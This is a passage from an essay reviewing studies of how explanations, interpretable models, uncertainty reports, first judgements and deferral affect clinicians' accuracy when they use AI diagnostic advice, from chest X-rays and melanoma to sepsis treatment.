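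### Advice that is wrong

The most direct test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The study ran between April 2022 and January 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

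Clinicians reviewed the first two cases without AI, and 73.0% of their assessments were right. For the next six, they saw predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first two cases, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
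|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased model, explanations improved their accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). At best, explanations restored about two-thirds of the accuracy lost because of the model's bias, and they may have reduced accuracy further. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients did not have.

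Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the biased model using only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Her team expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions, but they did not.

The figures do slightly favour explanations in both rows. Going by the table, if a hospital's model behaved like the biased one for some patients and like the standard one for the rest, it would do more harm than good once about 20% of its predictions were biased, or about 33% if it gave explanations. But the uncertainty is large enough that explanations may make no difference. The participants were also younger than average, answered a web survey and were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better.

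The problem also occurs outside imaging. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose less accurately than they did without AI.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared different ways of presenting a network's output to 302 clinicians, who sorted skin lesions into seven categories. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, the clinicians saw a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability of cancer, or images of similar lesions. With a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The other two formats did not produce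 such a gain, perhaps because neither directly addressed which of the seven diagnoses was right. When the researchers made the AI faulty, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

Similar images are a kind of explanation, but the clinicians saw them instead of the probabilities, so this did not test the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction.

### Advice that is right

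Explanations have helped more in experiments where the advice was correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed eight chest X-rays to radiologists and to physicians specializing in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human radiologist. Some physicians also saw marks on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible. The analysis covers 222 physicians and six of the eight X-rays. It excludes one X-ray that was normal, and so had nothing to mark, and one whose marks were missing because of a technical fault.

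The marks raised the accuracy of the internists and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points, to the same level as the radiologists'. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, although the marks seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case. The internists and emergency physicians also rated advice with marks as better, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the marks hardly affected anyone's confidence.

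All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who followed it without looking at the X-ray would have scored 100%. The results therefore show how marks affect physicians' acceptance of good advice, but not whether marks would help them reject bad advice or make them more likely to accept it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges the same limitation. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was wrong.

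In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians correct and incorrect simulated AI advice on chest X-rays, and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of explanation. One marked the relevant region of the X-ray, and the other showed a typical example from another patient. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked region were more accurate than those who saw the example. They also decided more quickly whether to follow the advice, which the study used as a measure of trust in the explanation, and this was true for both correct and incorrect advice.

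Marked regions may not always be better than examples. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) compares Prinster's result with an experiment on general-knowledge tasks in which examples did better. People in that experiment saw several examples and learned whether the AI had been right about them, while Prinster's physicians saw only one image. The results may differ because of how much useful information each display contained, rather than the type of explanation.

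### Accuracy, confidence and trust in diagnosing melanoma

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a more detailed kind of explanation in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They share Ghassemi's concern that doctors will read their own reasons into a map that shows only which parts of an image a network used. Their system therefore names the features that dermatologists look for and shows where they are.

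Dermatologists in the study diagnosed lesions first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation of it. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from about 66% without AI to about 72% with the AI's diagnosis. It was about 73% with the explanation, but this further gain could be due to chance. The dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system did rise significantly when they saw the explanations.

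A clinician's greater confidence helps a patient only if the diagnosis is right. A dermatologist who is more confident that a melanoma is harmless may skip the biopsy that would have shown she was wrong.

A later experiment had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explainable AI than with a standard AI without explanations. They also fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement made them work harder. But the overall figure combines cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so the gain could have come from accepting more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both.

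The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which explanations added little to surgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% once they also saw a saliency map. The gain from the map was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from looking at the scan again, because the surgeons saw the three conditions in a fixed order. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7% of those covered) that the review judged to be at low risk of bias.

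### Interpretable models

All these experiments added an explanation to advice, whereas Rudin wants hospitals to use models that need no added explanation. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns* (2024), by Barnett, Guo, Rudin and colleagues, describes such a model for reading EEGs in intensive care. The model, a neural network, sorts recordings into six patterns, including seizures, and shows the past recordings it found most similar. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without its help. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%.

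That is a large gain, but it was measured against reading without AI. The team also built an opaque network, which was less accurate on its own than the interpretable one, but the readers did not use it. The readers might have gained as much from an equally accurate network that gave only its answer.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. The study tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians in three hospital departments in China. AICare predicts dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit and how much weight the model gave to each test result. A language model adds a written summary.

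A doctor can follow much less of AICare's calculation than of CURB65's, although Zhu and colleagues call AICare interpretable. She can see which results the neural network weighted most heavily, but not how it calculated the risk from those weights. The written summary is a post-hoc explanation.

Each clinician judged five patients with AICare and five from the plain record, starting with one or the other at random. AICare reduced clinicians' reported workload from 47.5 to 41.6 on a 100-point scale and raised their confidence from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy only for the eight clinicians in one department. Those clinicians were right in 29 of 40 judgments with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients, a higher rate than the clinicians achieved with its help.

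The researchers deliberately chose some patients for whom the model was wrong, which was a good way to study whether clinicians catch errors. But they did not report accuracy separately for those patients, and a sample of ten patients would have included very few errors to analyse. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the ten died. The model's reported sensitivity and specificity are consistent with three deaths, but another table lists five.

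The interviews with clinicians are more useful. One chief physician noticed that the written summary listed a digestive disease as a risk when the patient's record showed none. Another distrusted the model because it gave great weight to a kidney marker that she thought irrelevant in that context. A third physician was surprised by the model's emphasis on sodium and said it had "opened up my thinking". So clinicians use the displayed reasoning to question a model, although their objections are not always right. The kidney marker, for example, might have predicted death for a reason the second physician did not know.

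Researchers could easily create the missing control group by hiding an interpretable model's workings and showing only its answer. That group would then have an opaque model with the same accuracy and exactly the same errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) did this outside medicine in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In their experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some saw how a simple formula reached its prediction, and others saw only the prediction.

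People who saw the formula were better at predicting its output when it used few features. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted participants from what was unusual about the apartment. The participants were members of the public, and a neurologist reading an EEG may well do better, but the result contradicts the assumption that people who can read a model will catch more of its errors.

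### Why an explanation may not expose an error

An explanation can warn a doctor only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Suppose that a network is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and its map looks odd for 4 of those 10. It also looks odd for 18 of the 90 patients about whom the network is right, because maps often mark strange regions even when the diagnosis is correct. The chance of an error when the map looks odd is:

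4 / (4 + 18) ≈ 18%

An error is nearly twice as likely when the map is odd, but the network is still right more than four times out of five. A doctor who rejected its answer whenever the map was odd would discard 18 correct answers to avoid 4 wrong ones. A doctor who has learned that the network is usually right despite an odd map may start to ignore all odd maps, which would explain the behaviour of Jabbour's clinicians.

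When the map looks sensible, it can persuade the doctor of a wrong answer. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* studied this effect in ten cases by keeping the AI's recommended dose but secretly replacing its explanation with a false one, made by shuffling how much each factor had contributed. If false explanations persuade doctors as well as true ones do, doctors are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. Ten cases are too few to measure this precisely, and the study's score combined accuracy with confidence.

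Checking also takes time. Among the 12 AICare users with usable screen recordings, experienced physicians took 132 seconds per patient with the system and 114 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would add 12 minutes over 40 patients. Several users called the main chart "messy" or "overwhelming".

The hardest problem is that checking an explanation may require the skill the advice was meant to supply. A radiologist can see that a marked region contains a fold of skin and not a tumour, but she is also the least likely to need the mark. An emergency doctor who cannot tell the two apart is the least able to recognise a wrong mark, although Gaube's results suggest that such doctors benefit most from correct ones.

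The AICare recordings seem to fit this account, because senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times per patient, compared with 0.6 times for juniors. But there were only three juniors and, judging by the participants' listed backgrounds, they were one resident and two nurses with more than ten years' experience. The difference may reflect profession as much as seniority. Looking at a curve more often also does not prove that a clinician finds more errors.

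Some checks need less skill. The physician who caught the false digestive disease only had to compare the summary with the record. An explanation is most useful when it includes a claim that the doctor can check more easily than she could solve the whole case. A quotation of the sentence a language model relied on allows this kind of check, but a coloured patch on an X-ray usually does not.

Explanations can also help by drawing attention to evidence that a person has missed. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people without medical training who read radiology reports, found that some participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one after seeing an explanation of an AI's wrong answer. Clinicians might do this too, but they usually have fewer gaps in their understanding for an explanation to fill.

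The FDA's independent review criterion reflects the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation need not rely primarily on the software. These experiments suggest that showing clinicians the basis does not ensure that they review it well.

### Uncertainty, first judgements and deferral

If explanations seldom reveal which outputs are wrong, a model could instead report how uncertain each output is. A doctor can see from a calibrated probability of 60% that she should be careful, without having to interpret a heat map. But she also has to respond to the number correctly. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw probabilities, and the uncertain ones could make their assessments worse. A model that has learned a shortcut may also assign high probabilities to wrong answers, so those probabilities might not reveal a bias like the one in Jabbour's experiment.

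Another approach is to have clinicians record a judgement before they see the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer beforehand agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

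Asking clinicians for their own judgement first therefore protects them against bad advice, but it also leads them to reject some good advice. If a model is right 90% of the time, w must rise by nine points to offset each point lost from r. In Everett's trial, too, clinicians who saw the language model's assessment first scored slightly higher than those who gave their own first. Asking for a first judgement makes more sense where the model is often wrong, or where a hospital wants its doctors to maintain their skills.

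Deferral removes the need to judge the advice. The model decides the cases in which it is reliable and passes the others to a clinician. Take the model that marks 80% of its answers as firm and is right about 97% of those, but only 62% of the doubtful ones. If it decides the firm cases and a doctor who is right 80% of the time decides the rest, their combined accuracy is:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 80% = 93.6%

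The model alone would be 90% accurate and the doctor alone 80%. But cases where the model's output is uncertain may also be hard for the doctor. If she is right about only 62% of them, the arrangement is no more accurate than the model alone.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to existing records. Its system, CoDoC, learns from past cases when to accept a model's output and when to defer to clinicians. On data from British breast screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

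These figures come from a simulation, so they do not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the doubtful mammograms. Deferral also moves responsibility for cases where the model is confident away from the clinician, which is a drawback for anyone who values the clinician's accountability. The model does not have to be interpretable, but deferral requires past cases with reliable diagnoses from the hospital that will use it.

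### Cues for reasoning

All these methods treat the AI's output as an answer that a clinician accepts or rejects. Sivaraman and colleagues think this is too narrow, because information can change how a clinician thinks about a case without telling her what to conclude. They call such information "reasoning cues".

They tested eight cues on decisions about sepsis, where doctors often disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure. For each patient, a neural network found the 100 most similar past patients. The screen then showed facts such as how many of them died, how their doctors treated them, whether outcomes differed between treatments, and which features of the new patient were unusual. Twenty-five doctors training in intensive care thought aloud as they worked through four difficult cases, three with some of the cues and one without AI.

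One patient had received a lot of fluid and needed increasing amounts of oxygen. Of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered giving them and nine of those 12 did. One of the six doctors without AI considered them. A mention was enough to prompt a doctor to consider the drugs, whatever else the screen showed about them. This helps if the doctor has overlooked a good treatment, but a mention might also prompt her to consider a bad one.

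For another patient, the screen flagged a history of heart valve disease as unusual. This prompted four of the five doctors who saw it to look for further evidence. They decided that the problem had been resolved, so she could safely receive more fluid, whereas the AI's data would have led it to suggest giving less.

By contrast, the researchers saw no influence from the cue most like an ordinary explanation, a list of the features that the patient shared with similar patients. Doctors were more interested in what did not fit. They also wanted the cues at the right time. One doctor said they would "still want to look through first myself", and others saw little use for AI when a guideline already settled the decision.

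Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the cues led to better decisions, and in these cases nobody knows for certain which treatment was best. Their work does offer ideas to test. For example, doctors might catch more errors when shown unusual features than when shown the features that support the model's answer, because unusual features give them a reason to look for evidence against that answer.

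### What this means for the argument from clinicians' behaviour

In the invented example used to test Hatherley and colleagues' argument, doctors using the interpretable model had to catch more of its errors, raising w from 0.30 to about 0.44, to make up for its three-point loss in accuracy. No experiment described here shows that seeing a model's reasons helps clinicians catch that many more errors. The best evidence suggests that post-hoc explanations of images have a small benefit or none. The effect of interpretable models on clinicians is unknown, because neither the EEG study nor the AICare study compared its model with an equally accurate opaque one.

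The argument could still succeed if explanations raise r. In the same example, r needed to rise only from 0.92 to about 0.94, and the marks in Gaube's experiment raised the accuracy of non-radiologist physicians by more than that when the advice was right. If clinicians reject too much good advice, as physicians using language models often do, reasons that persuade them to accept it could benefit many patients.

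But if the benefit comes from persuading doctors to accept correct advice, a hospital has little reason to prefer an interpretable model. It may get the same benefit by adding marks to a more accurate opaque model, though it would have to check that the marks do not persuade doctors to accept wrong advice just as easily. Jabbour recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour in a model before hospitals deploy it, so that finding such errors does not depend on the doctors who use it.
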